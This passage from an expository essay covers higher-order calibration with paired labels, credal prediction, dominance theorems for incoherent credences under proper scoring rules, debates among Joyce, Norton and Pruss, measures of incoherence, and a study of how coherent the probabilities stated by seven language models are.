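*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a network that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 to a large group of scans. Every scan in the group might be ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the network can't tell them apart. With one label per scan, half the labels are positive in both cases. But if two doctors label each scan independently, they agree only half the time in the first case and always agree in the second.

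Ignorance here means how much the true probabilities vary among cases that the network treats alike, rather than a spread-out belief. Researchers can measure this variation without deciding whether the network believes anything.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained networks to predict pairs of labels, scoring each pair with the ordinary logarithmic rule. To estimate the variance, they took a label's probability given that the other label in the pair was the same, subtracted the label's probability without that condition, and multiplied the difference by the latter. For the flat belief about a coin, this gives 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2), which is again 1/12. They prove that the estimate is right on average if the pair forecasts are calibrated, meaning, for example, that pairs given a probability of 0.3 occur 30 per cent of the time.

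They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that more than 50 people each had labelled. The networks had to predict how people's labels would be divided, and the other methods learned from the same labels but treated the two in each pair as separate examples. The table compares the squared error that each method estimated for its own probabilities with the actual error, averaged over eight training runs:

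| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Calibration error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| Eight separate networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| SNGP network, single labels | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| SNGP network, pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

The evidential network also identified fewer photographs correctly (88.5 per cent, against 94.9 per cent for the pair-trained SNGP network), so its poor estimate may have causes other than the scoring rule. The last two rows are a fairer test because they compare networks of the same type and equal accuracy. Training on pairs cut the calibration error to about a fifth.

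A more recent method, from *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026), corrects a network after training. It adds a little random noise to the network's probability and to its estimate of its own variance. For each combination of the two numbers, it then uses cases with two labels each to estimate how often one label is positive and how often both are. In a simulation with deliberately undertrained networks and 20,000 labelled pairs, this reduced the combined error of the two numbers from 0.37 to 0.04.

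They also used real votes from 20 workers on each of 300 items. The task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree, while checking only 5 per cent of the items. Their method found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 30.9 for a method that corrected only the probability and 49.8 for perfect knowledge. However, the researchers constructed the numbers that stood in for a network's output so that neither number alone could separate divided items from nearly unanimous ones. The result shows that paired labels contain the missing information, but not how large the gain would be with an ordinary network.

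Most datasets have only one label for each case. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) notes that a network trained to predict pairs from such data can estimate only its total uncertainty, unless the researcher makes assumptions about how the data arose.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test of second-order forecasts that uses single labels. The test groups all the cases for which a network outputs the same distribution, with mean m and variance v. It then compares v with the average squared distance between the group's actual frequency of positive labels and the probabilities in that distribution. But this average is always (frequency − m)² + v, so the network passes whenever the frequency equals m. For a coin known to be fair, a network would pass with either Beta(1, 1) or Beta(100, 100). The test can still find errors that ordinary calibration misses, for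 example if forecasts of 0.5 are too high when the network outputs a wide distribution and too low when it outputs a narrow one.

### Where credal predictors get their intervals

Networks that output sets of probabilities also need something other than a score on single outcomes to determine how wide those sets should be. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, use the training data. They shift a trained network's probabilities up and down and keep every value for which the likelihood of the training data stays above a chosen fraction of its original level.

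For a coin that has landed heads in 5 of 10 tosses, a threshold of one tenth gives the interval [0.20, 0.80]. With 50 heads in 100 tosses, it shrinks to [0.39, 0.61]. The interval narrows with more evidence, as it should, but its width also depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold to one half would narrow the first interval to [0.32, 0.68].

Wang and Chau train a network using disagreement among the people who label the data. If 70 per cent of them call a picture a cat, the training target is the set of all distributions that give "cat" at least 0.7. One part of the network minimizes its worst-case loss over that set, another minimizes its best-case loss, and the network outputs the range between their two predictions. On CIFAR-10H, it classified 87.0 per cent of the pictures correctly and had a calibration error of 2.9 per cent, compared with 85.0 and 9.5 per cent for an evidential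 network.

Those figures and the guarantee that Wang and Chau prove both describe the average of the two predictions. The width depends on their rule for turning votes into sets, and that rule can represent disagreement as ignorance. If 50 people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", the rule allows any probability from 0.5 to 1 for one of the labels, although 50 votes are good evidence that people in general are about evenly divided.

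### Questions with only one outcome

Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a patient's health outcome happens only once. A second doctor can read the same scan, but training on the doctors' labels would score the network on how well it predicts doctors' opinions, and the doctors may all be wrong.

Pairing different patients whom the network treats alike doesn't solve this. If two scans are drawn at random from the X-ray group, each patient has a one-half chance of needing a cast, so the labels agree half the time whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. Pairs of different cases can only reveal uncertainty about something the cases share. A doctor who doesn't know how well a new drug works can forecast whether two patients will both recover. That forecast shows how unsure the doctor is about the drug's recovery rate, just as a forecast of two tosses does for a coin's bias.

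A single election has no such pair. Suppose two forecasters each give a candidate a probability of 0.5, one after studying hundreds of polls and the other after reading none. Under any score that depends only on who wins, the same reports have the best expected score for both forecasters. A scorer could ask them to forecast the next poll together with the result, which would show how far that poll would move each of them. But this measures only how they respond to one piece of evidence, and a forecaster might ignore the poll because they think it is unreliable rather than because they already know a lot.

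Bengs and colleagues conclude that second-order learning needs a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the data, and that this choice affects how much uncertainty remains. After five heads in ten tosses, a flat prior becomes Beta(6, 6), while a Beta(100, 100) prior becomes Beta(105, 105), which is much narrower. An observer who knows the prior and the data can calculate the width of the resulting distribution. If the forecaster keeps either private, the observer has to trust the stated width, because scoring a single outcome gives the forecaster no reason to state it honestly.

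## What does a proper score lead an incoherent forecaster to report?

The earlier sections covered imprecise forecasters, whose sets contain only coherent probabilities but who cannot settle on one. An incoherent forecaster has a definite credence in every event, but together these credences violate the probability axioms. In the earlier example, someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.7 in no rain would accept bets that guarantee a loss of 0.30.

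Under the Brier score, the honest report of 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather has a total penalty of 0.65 if it rains and 0.45 if it stays dry. The coherent report of 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the penalty by 0.045 in both cases, so the honest report is a poor one. (The sure loss and this reduction can each serve as a measure of how incoherent the credences are.) It is much less clear which report the forecaster will give instead.

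### The dominance theorem

De Finetti proved geometrically that every incoherent forecast is dominated, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. On a graph with the forecast for rain on one axis and the forecast for no rain on the other, the coherent pairs form the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the perfect forecast, which is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it stays dry.

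The perpendicular from (0.6, 0.7) meets the line at (0.45, 0.55). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving from the first point to the second reduces the squared distance to every point on the line by 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. Both corners are on the line, so the penalty falls by 0.045 whatever the weather. A coherent forecaster can't lower the penalty in both cases, because moving along the line towards one corner leads away from the other, and moving off the line only adds distance.

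*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) extended the theorem from the Brier score to any continuous, strictly proper score that is additive, meaning that the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each event. The proof starts from the penalty that an honest forecaster expects and reverses its sign. For the Brier score this gives the upward-bending curve x² − x, where x is the forecast. The penalty for a forecast is then the gap between the curve and its tangent at that forecast, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. For a 0.6 forecast of rain, for example, the gap is 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry.

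These gaps, called Bregman divergences, are enough like squared distances that a version of Pythagoras's theorem holds, so Predd and colleagues can repeat de Finetti's argument. Under the logarithmic score, the coherent pair nearest to 0.6 and 0.7 is about 0.445 and 0.555, and reporting it instead improves the score by about 0.095 whatever the weather.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, next dropped the additivity condition and claimed that the theorem still holds. The theorem is true without additivity, but Nielsen (2022), in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, found mistakes in Pettigrew's proof and supplied a correct one. At about the same time, Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, gave a different, geometric proof.

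Nielsen's proof asks how a coherent forecaster would view the incoherent report. Under the Brier score, someone with a credence of p in rain expects a report of 0.6 and 0.7 to cost more than their own report by

(0.6 − p)² + (0.3 − p)².

This excess is smallest when p is 0.45, where it equals 0.045. Nielsen proves that the excess always reaches a minimum for some coherent forecaster, and that this forecaster's report beats the incoherent one by at least that minimum whatever happens. If the incoherent report risks an infinite penalty, a slightly different coherent report may be needed. Pettigrew had inferred from the function's shape that a minimum exists, but a function of that shape can jump at the edge of its range and have no lowest point.

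The proof requires only that every coherent forecaster expects their own report to do at least as well as any other, and strictly better than any incoherent one. This condition is weaker than strict propriety.

Schervish and colleagues show, however, that under a discontinuous score there may be no coherent forecast that dominates an incoherent one. For example, add to the Brier score a penalty of 0.5 for each forecast on the wrong side of one half, and 0.25 for a forecast of exactly one half. The score is still strictly proper, because anyone with a credence above one half expects a smaller penalty for a forecast above it. A report of 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather always has one forecast on the wrong side, so it totals 1.15 if it rains and 0.95 if it stays dry. Any coherent report other than 0.5 for each has both forecasts on the wrong side in one kind of weather, where its penalties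 alone come to 1 and its total exceeds 1.5. A report of 0.5 for each totals 1 in either weather, which is worse than the incoherent report's 0.95 when it stays dry.

Under this score, only incoherent reports, such as 0.55 and 0.65, or a lottery can dominate the report of 0.6 and 0.7. Someone who reports 0.45 and 0.55 with probability 0.6, and 0.55 and 0.45 otherwise, has average penalties of 1.125 and 0.885. Schervish and colleagues prove that such a lottery always exists if the strictly proper scores are continuous at the two points where a forecaster is certain and right.

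Pruss's proof assumes that whenever the penalties of a series of coherent forecasts approach a limit, some coherent forecast gets exactly that limit. All continuous scores satisfy this assumption. The score with fines violates it because the penalties approach 1.5 and 0.5 as the forecast for rain rises towards 0.5, and no coherent forecast gets those penalties. Pruss has since shown that the result still holds for some discontinuous scores, such as one that adds a penalty for giving zero credence to what then happened.

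All these versions cover only finitely many propositions. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, calls this a significant limitation, since Dutch book arguments don't share it.

### Which coherent report?

The theorem gives someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.7 in no rain a reason not to report them, but it doesn't determine what to report instead. Under the Brier score, every coherent pair that puts rain between about 0.43 and 0.47 dominates the honest report. A forecaster who only wants to avoid being dominated can report any coherent pair, including 0.9 and 0.1.

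The range of dominating pairs also depends on the score. One strictly proper score penalizes a forecast x by x¹⁰ if the event doesn't happen and by x¹⁰ − (10/9)x⁹ + 1/9 if it does. Under this score, the coherent pairs that dominate 0.6 and 0.7 give rain a probability between about 0.31 and 0.34. That range doesn't overlap with the one for the Brier score, so no coherent pair dominates the incoherent one under both scores.

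Aaron Bronfman raised this as an objection to the accuracy argument for coherence, and Joyce discusses it at length in *Accuracy and Coherence*. If several scores are equally reasonable measures of accuracy, someone with incoherent credences can't move to any particular coherent pair without risking a loss on one of those scores. Joyce replies that the objection fails if a single score is correct in each context, even if nobody knows which it is. A paid forecaster doesn't have this problem, because the scorer announces the rule, but must still choose from a range.

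A coherent forecaster would choose a report by comparing expected penalties. Strict propriety doesn't determine what an incoherent forecaster will report, because it is defined only for forecasters whose credences are probabilities. We have to decide how to use the credences 0.6 and 0.7 as weights, and the two most obvious ways give different results.

One way to calculate the expected penalty is to treat each event separately and weight the case where it doesn't happen by one minus the forecaster's credence in it. A forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.7 in no rain then chooses a report x for rain to minimize 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x², and a report y for no rain to minimize 0.7(1 − y)² + 0.3y². The best reports are 0.6 and 0.7, so the forecaster reports honestly.

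But this method gives dry weather a weight of 0.4 in the first calculation and 0.7 in the second. The expected penalties for the honest reports are 0.24 and 0.21, or 0.45 in total, although the actual total will be either 0.45 or 0.65. For the coherent pair 0.45 and 0.55, the expected total is 0.495. The forecaster therefore expects switching to the coherent pair to raise the total penalty by 0.045, when it would actually lower it by 0.045 whatever the weather.

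The other way is to use the stated credences as the weights for the two kinds of weather. The forecaster then minimizes

0.6[(1 − x)² + y²] + 0.7[x² + (1 − y)²].

The terms containing x are smallest when x is 0.6/1.3, and those containing y are smallest when y is 0.7/1.3, so the best report is about 0.46 and 0.54, the original credences divided by their sum. Every strictly proper score leads to the same report, because dividing both weights by 1.3 turns them into probabilities without changing which report has the lowest weighted penalty.

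### Norton's objection

Norton (2021), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, bases an objection on this second calculation. He argues that proper scores reward people for lying about their credences when those credences are not probabilities. This does no harm when a scorer already knows that the forecaster's credences are probabilities. But in his view, philosophers who use the same scores to prove that credences ought to be probabilities are assuming their conclusion.

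As a claim about incentives, this depends on using 0.6 and 0.7 together as weights. Norton acknowledges that the result isn't really an expectation, since a fixed penalty of 1 would have an "expected" value of 1.3. Someone who considers each event separately would not want to lie. However, the dominance theorem supports a similar conclusion without any weights. A forecaster who adds up the penalties can see that reporting 0.45 and 0.55 gives a lower total than reporting 0.6 and 0.7 whatever the weather, and can prefer it without relying on any credences.

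Norton also argues that the accuracy argument is fragile. Changing the exponent in the Brier score from 2 to n makes the penalties (1 − x)ⁿ and xⁿ. With only two outcomes, the undominated pairs of credences still add up to 1 for any n above 1, so the example of rain and no rain doesn't reveal the problem. With three or more outcomes, undominated credences add up to 1 only if n is 2. For three outcomes and an exponent of 2.01, a credence of about 0.3349 in each outcome dominates a credence of one third in each. For an exponent of 1.99, the dominating credence is about 0.3318.

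Larger changes have much larger effects, as in Norton's example with 28 outcomes and an exponent of 4. A credence of 1/4 in each outcome, for a total of 7, has a penalty of about 0.42 whichever outcome occurs, while the coherent credence of 1/28 in each has a penalty of about 0.86.

A different choice of penalties would restore the usual theorem. For example, the score is strictly proper if the penalty is x⁴ when the event doesn't happen and x⁴ − (4/3)x³ plus a constant when it does. Norton argues that once one penalty is fixed, hardly any choice of the other makes the score strictly proper. He thinks that someone who cared only about accuracy, and had no prior attachment to probabilities, would have no reason to insist on a choice that does.

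For eliciting beliefs, the exponent matters less than this suggests. A theorem that Dennis Lindley published in 1982, which Joyce and Predd and colleagues both discuss, shows that under a wide class of scores the undominated reports are probabilities in code. With an exponent of 4, the scorer decodes a report x as

x³ / (x³ + (1 − x)³).

A report of 1/4 becomes 1/28, which is also the credence of a coherent forecaster who would report 1/4 under that score. Reports that add up to 7 can therefore come from someone whose credences add up to 1, and reports of 0.46 and 0.54, which add up to 1, can come from someone whose credences add up to 1.3. Whether the reports are coherent depends on both the score and the forecaster's credences.

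### Pruss's expectations for incoherent credences

Norton leaves the defender of incoherent credences without a satisfactory way to calculate expectations. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, supplies one, which he calls a level set integral. One ranks the possible results of a choice from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement from one result to the next, multiplied by the credence that the result will be at least that good. If the credences are probabilities, this gives the ordinary expectation.

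The method places mild requirements on credences. An impossible proposition must have credence 0, a certain one must have credence 1, and no proposition may have a higher credence than one it implies. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.7 in no rain meet these requirements if the person is certain that it will either rain or not. Pruss proves that anyone whose credences meet the requirements will always assign a higher value to one option than to another if the first is better in every case.

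This is enough to avoid the sure loss. Taken alone, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.6, and one that pays 1 if it doesn't rain is worth 0.7. Together they always pay 1, so the pair is worth 1 and the person won't give 1.30 for it. *Previsions for inconsistent credences and arguments for probabilism* (Pruss, 2019) applies this to tickets offered one at a time, with the rule that people should value each new bet together with those they already hold. Someone who has paid 0.60 for the rain ticket will then pay at most 0.40 for the other. If the no-rain ticket comes first, the prices are 0.70 and 0.30.

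That protects the bettor, but the scorer doesn't learn both 0.6 and 0.7 in either order. The two prices add up to 1 each time, and the scorer learns from the second only how the bettor avoids a loss on the first.

Pruss's method doesn't lead to honest reporting under the Brier score either. The worst result is now the largest penalty, and an improvement is a reduction in that penalty. The honest report has a penalty of 0.65 if it rains, and dry weather reduces it by 0.20, so the expected penalty is 0.65 − 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.51. The best report is 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather. Its penalty is 0.98 if it rains and 0.18 if it stays dry, so the expected penalty is 0.98 − 0.7 × 0.80, or 0.42.

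The answer also depends on whether the forecaster thinks in terms of gains or losses. In his 2019 post, Pruss applied the integral to the penalties. The forecaster then starts from the smaller penalty and adds the possible increase, multiplied by the credence that it will occur. With credences of 0.6 and 0.7, the best report is then 0.5 for each. Credences that add up to more than 1 give too much weight to whatever they multiply, so they make the forecaster optimistic when they multiply gains and pessimistic when they multiply losses.

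| How the forecaster chooses | Report for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each event by itself | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Nearest coherent pair | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| Stated credences as weights | 0.46 and 0.54 | 0.580 | 0.426 |
| Pruss's method, counting improvements | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Pruss's method, counting losses | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

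All five rows describe someone with the same two credences facing the same score.

### Can a score be proper for incoherent credences?

The Brier score was designed for people who use ordinary expectations, so a defender of incoherent credences might want a different score. Pruss defines propriety relative to a generalised expectation. A score is proper in this sense if everyone whose credences count as rational, coherent or not, expects their own credences to do at least as well as any others, and strictly proper if they expect their own to do better than any others.

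In 2019 Pruss observed that no strict score of this kind could be additive. Coherent people have ordinary expectations, so such a score would also be strictly proper in the usual sense. If it were additive and continuous, the theorem of Predd and colleagues would apply, and some coherent credences would have a lower penalty than 0.6 and 0.7 whatever happened. Someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 would then expect the coherent ones to do better, because Pruss's method always gives a lower expected penalty to credences whose penalty is lower in every case. That contradicts the requirement that they expect their own credences to do best.

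He suggested that the defender should therefore reject additivity, and his later paper gives a separate reason to think it is wrong. Two people, Alice and Darin, are guessing Bob's age. Alice has a credence of 0.9 that Bob is 77 and 0.1 that he is 78, while Darin has 0.9 for 27 and 0.1 for 28. Both give every other single age a credence of 0 and, incoherently, they agree about all wider groups of ages. If Bob is 76, Alice seems closer to the truth, and if he is 26, Darin does. But the difference between their additive scores depends only on the four propositions about which they disagree. All four are false in both cases, so the difference is the same whether Bob is 76 or 26.

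The example is a good reason not to treat additivity as obvious, and Joyce also leaves open whether accuracy is a property of single credences or of whole systems of them. But rejecting additivity no longer avoids the theorem, because Nielsen and Pruss have proved it without that assumption. The same contradiction arises for any score that is continuous for coherent credences and strictly proper in the generalised sense.

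In the 2019 post, Pruss then constructed a non-additive score that was supposed to be strictly proper for incoherent credences. It was a sum of many simple scores, and Pruss withdrew it after a commenter pointed out that a sum of proper scores need not be proper when expectations aren't additive. The commenter then gave a short argument that no score treating the two outcomes alike could be strictly proper for incoherent credences. Under such a score, a report of 0.5 for each outcome gets a fixed penalty whatever happens, and so does a report of 0.6 for each. The expectation of a fixed penalty is that penalty, so everyone agrees about which report is better, or that they tie. The people who hold these credences therefore can't each expect their own report to be better.

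Pruss later proved more generally that, under his method, no score is strictly proper for the rational credences if they include all those that meet his mild requirements. This holds even for scores with discontinuous penalties.

Some scores are proper, but not strictly proper, for incoherent forecasters. Pruss shows how to extend any bounded proper score, such as the Brier score, from coherent credences to incoherent ones. The scorer gives each incoherent report the same penalties as the coherent report that a person with those credences would consider best. A report of 0.6 and 0.7 then gets the penalties for 0.3 and 0.7, which are 0.98 and 0.18, and a forecaster with those credences loses nothing by reporting them.

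The resulting score isn't additive, because the effect of changing the forecast for rain depends on the forecast for no rain. When the forecast for no rain is 0.7, raising the forecast for rain from 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't change the penalty. When the forecast for no rain is 0.4, the same change does affect it. A report of 0.3 and 0.4 gets the same penalty as 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.50 whether or not it rains, while the coherent report of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't.

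This is of little use to a scorer, because the honest report ties with 0.3 and 0.7 and the forecaster has no reason to choose one over the other. The earlier theorems had the same kind of tie, between an honest interval and a single number.

### The reply from accuracy

Joyce uses scores to judge credences, not public reports of them, so he doesn't regard a move from 0.6 and 0.7 to a coherent pair as lying. He also doesn't think believers choose their credences to get a good score. For him, the remedy for dominated credences is to change one's mind. The incentive to misreport that Norton describes arises when scores are used to judge reports.

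Joyce's answer to Norton's question about the choice of score begins with cases in which a coherent credence is clearly right. Someone who knows that a die is fair and nothing else relevant should have a credence of 1/6 in each face. Under the score with an exponent of 4, this person would expect a credence of about 0.37 in each face to be more accurate. This violates Joyce's requirement of immodesty, so he rejects the score. Since any set of probabilities could in principle be the known chances of something, the same reasoning rules out every score that isn't strictly proper.

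This reply doesn't assume that credences must be coherent, only that coherent ones are sometimes right. Norton objects that it still privileges probabilities over other credences, and Pruss's definition makes the objection precise. People who think some incoherent credences are rational will want those credences to pass Joyce's test too, using the expectations that go with them, but no score can meet that demand and also satisfy the dominance theorem.

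Joyce's argument is stronger when the evidence consists of known chances, because chances are coherent and nobody could learn that the chances of rain and no rain were 0.6 and 0.7. Norton and Pruss argue more convincingly against the claim that accuracy alone refutes someone who already accepts incoherent credences and has a workable way of acting on them. Pruss himself reaches roughly this conclusion, as he thinks the accuracy argument has real force for people undecided about incoherent credences but very little for those committed to them.

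### What a scorer can learn

The two sides disagree less about elicitation than they appear to. The dominance theorem implies that, under a continuous and strictly proper score, forecasters who notice and avoid dominated reports will never report incoherent credences, so a coherent report from them is no evidence that their credences were coherent. Norton reaches the same result with a less secure argument. Pruss shows that incoherent forecasters can have consistent preferences among reports, but these preferences don't lead them to reveal their credences.

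The scorer also cannot recover the forecaster's credences from the report alone. A forecaster who divides each credence by their sum reports 0.46 and 0.54 whether the credences are 0.6 and 0.7 or 0.3 and 0.35. One who moves to the nearest coherent pair reports 0.45 and 0.55 whether the credences are 0.6 and 0.7 or 0.5 and 0.6. Both methods reduce two independent numbers to one, because the reported pair must sum to 1.

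If the scorer knew that a forecaster always moved to the nearest coherent pair, a second score could recover the missing number. Counting the penalty for rain twice changes which pair is nearest and moves the rain forecast to 0.5. Counting the penalty for no rain twice moves it to 0.4. Only credences of 0.6 and 0.7 fit both forecasts. But a forecaster who used the stated credences as weights would report 0.46 under both scores, and the theory doesn't determine which kind of forecaster the scorer has.

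Scoring only one of the two forecasts, chosen by a coin toss, doesn't help either. The average penalty is then half the total, so reporting 0.45 and 0.55 still dominates the honest report, by 0.0225 instead of 0.045. The scorer has the best chance of getting both 0.6 and 0.7 by asking the two questions far enough apart that the forecaster considers each separately. A forecaster who expects both questions can plan the answers together and give 0.45 and 0.55, which guarantees a lower total penalty.

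## How incoherent are the probabilities that language models state?

Researchers can prevent a language model from coordinating its answers more easily than they can prevent a person from doing so. They can ask each question in a new conversation, where the model has no access to its other answers, and then check whether the answers are coherent. They don't have to wait to see what happens, because the probability axioms alone determine whether a set of answers is coherent.

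### Measuring incoherence

The simplest measure of incoherence is how far a set of answers departs from one rule of probability. Credences in rain and no rain should add up to 1, so 0.6 and 0.7 are off by 0.3.

De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, instead measure incoherence by the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.7 in no rain must fall by a total of at least 0.3. This total always equals the largest sure loss from a Dutch book in which no single bet has a stake above 1. Here, that is the 0.30 lost by buying one ticket on rain and one on no rain.

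If the limit of 1 applies to all the bets together, the opponent's best strategy is to sell half of each ticket. The buyer pays 0.65 and gets back 0.50, a loss of 0.15. This loss also equals the credences' distance from coherence, measured as the largest change to any one credence when the changes needed for coherence are spread as evenly as possible.

In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) divide the sure loss by the amount one side puts up. The two full tickets could pay 2 in total. The buyer puts up 1.30 of this and the seller puts up the other 0.70, so the loss of 0.30 can be divided by either amount.

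| Measure | Credences of 0.6 and 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Gap in the identity | 0.30 |
| Smallest total change, or sure loss with stakes up to 1 on each bet | 0.30 |
| Smallest even change, or sure loss per unit of total stake | 0.15 |
| Sure loss as a share of what the buyer puts up | 0.23 |
| Sure loss as a share of what the seller puts up | 0.43 |

The measures can differ on which of two people is more incoherent. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) gives an example in which exactly one of three events will happen. One person's credences are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the other's are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets add up to 1.5, so the gap in the identity is the same, but the seller's rate of profit is 1/3 against the first person and 3/7 against the second. The seller gets the higher rate against the second person by selling tickets on only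 the first two events.

Measured incoherence also depends on which questions are asked. Adding a question can never reduce the sure loss per unit of total stake, because it only gives the opponent more bets to choose from. So figures from two experiments are hard to compare unless both the measure and the questions are similar.

### Is less incoherence always better?

*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. This extends the dominance theorem to people who get closer to coherence without reaching it. But a smaller sure loss doesn't always mean better decisions. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives the example of Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent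 credences are 0.5 in each.

Suppose Joshua now has two options. The first pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails, and the second pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails. If he uses his credence of 0.2 in heads, he picks the first, which is worth 4.6 on average. With a credence of 0.5, he would pick the second, which is worth 3.8 on average. He should have kept his credence in heads and raised his credence in tails to 0.8.

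Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that updating on evidence can make someone more or less incoherent depending on what they happen to learn. A simplified version of his example uses a coin that has either two heads or two tails. A's credences in these possibilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and B's are 0.6 and 0.6. They see one toss and multiply each credence by the probability it gave to the result, so heads leaves the credence in two heads as it was and reduces the other to zero. Their totals then miss 1 by these amounts:

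| | Before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B is less incoherent than A before the toss and after tails, but more incoherent after heads. Babic thinks a judgement about who is more rational shouldn't depend on the toss, since both people respond to it in the same way.

The example depends on an unusual rule for updating. Bayesians normally rescale the new credences so that they add up to 1, which would make both A and B coherent after either result. Babic leaves this step out because it would erase the incoherence that the measure is supposed to compare. But without it, even a coherent person who starts with a credence of 0.5 in each possibility would have credences that add up to only 0.5 after the toss. So the objection seems to count against combining a graded measure with this rule, not against the measure itself.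 Babic also accepts the practical argument that people who are less incoherent have less to lose from a Dutch book.

De Bona and Staffel suggest a different rule. They count plans for updating as part of a person's credences and recommend plans that don't add to the person's possible sure loss. Suppose Jane and Clara both have a credence of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B without A" and, incoherently, 0.9 in B. If they learn B, Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in A and Clara plans to have 0.3. Both would end up coherent, but Jane's plan fits better with their equal credences in "A and B" and "B without A". For coherent people, the rule gives ordinary Bayesian updating. Schervish and his co-authors had found a related result for an incoherent bookmaker whose prices add up to less than 1. Setting the price of a conditional bet by the usual Bayesian ratio doesn't increase the opponent's rate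 of profit.

### Seven frontier models and the law of total probability

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether language models obey the law of total probability. Under this law, an event's probability is the average of its probabilities under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is.

One item asks whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives current reports and track records for several sources, including a gazette that may be careful or careless. The correct probability that the gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is

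0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the probability its other answers implied. He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a model's other answers implied 0.307 and its direct answer was 0.36, the gap would be 0.24. For probabilities near one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

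The items also covered fault diagnosis, tables of counts, and claims that were true only if several smaller claims were. Some prompts stated every number, and others used words such as "usually". Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, with instructions to use only the information provided and give a single probability. Potash also worded some items in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

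| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Scatter between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The average gap varies about 4.5-fold across models and is less than 2 percentage points for the two best. The persistent gap is a root-mean-square, so it gives extra weight to large gaps and can exceed the plain average. DeepSeek, for instance, was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

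Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps scattered around values other than zero, so asking again would not help. The estimates are rough because they come from 83 comparisons across 57 items. The 95 per cent intervals exclude zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Opus has an estimate of zero, but its interval runs up to 0.14, so the estimate doesn't show that Opus is more consistent than GPT.

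The persistent gaps were mostly specific to particular items. Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.14 higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's averaged 0.11 lower, but these averages were small compared with the differences between items, so no fixed correction could remove the gaps. All the models did well on simple calculations. On the hardest items, which combined verbal descriptions with several linked claims, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

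Larger gaps went with larger errors. Within each model, direct answers that differed from the implied answer by more than 0.5 had an average error 2.2 to 4.8 times that of answers within 0.1. Part of this is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap can still flag an unreliable answer when nobody knows the right one, but it doesn't show which of the two to trust. When the two answers were far apart, the direct one tended to be worse for Gemini and the implied one for Haiku.

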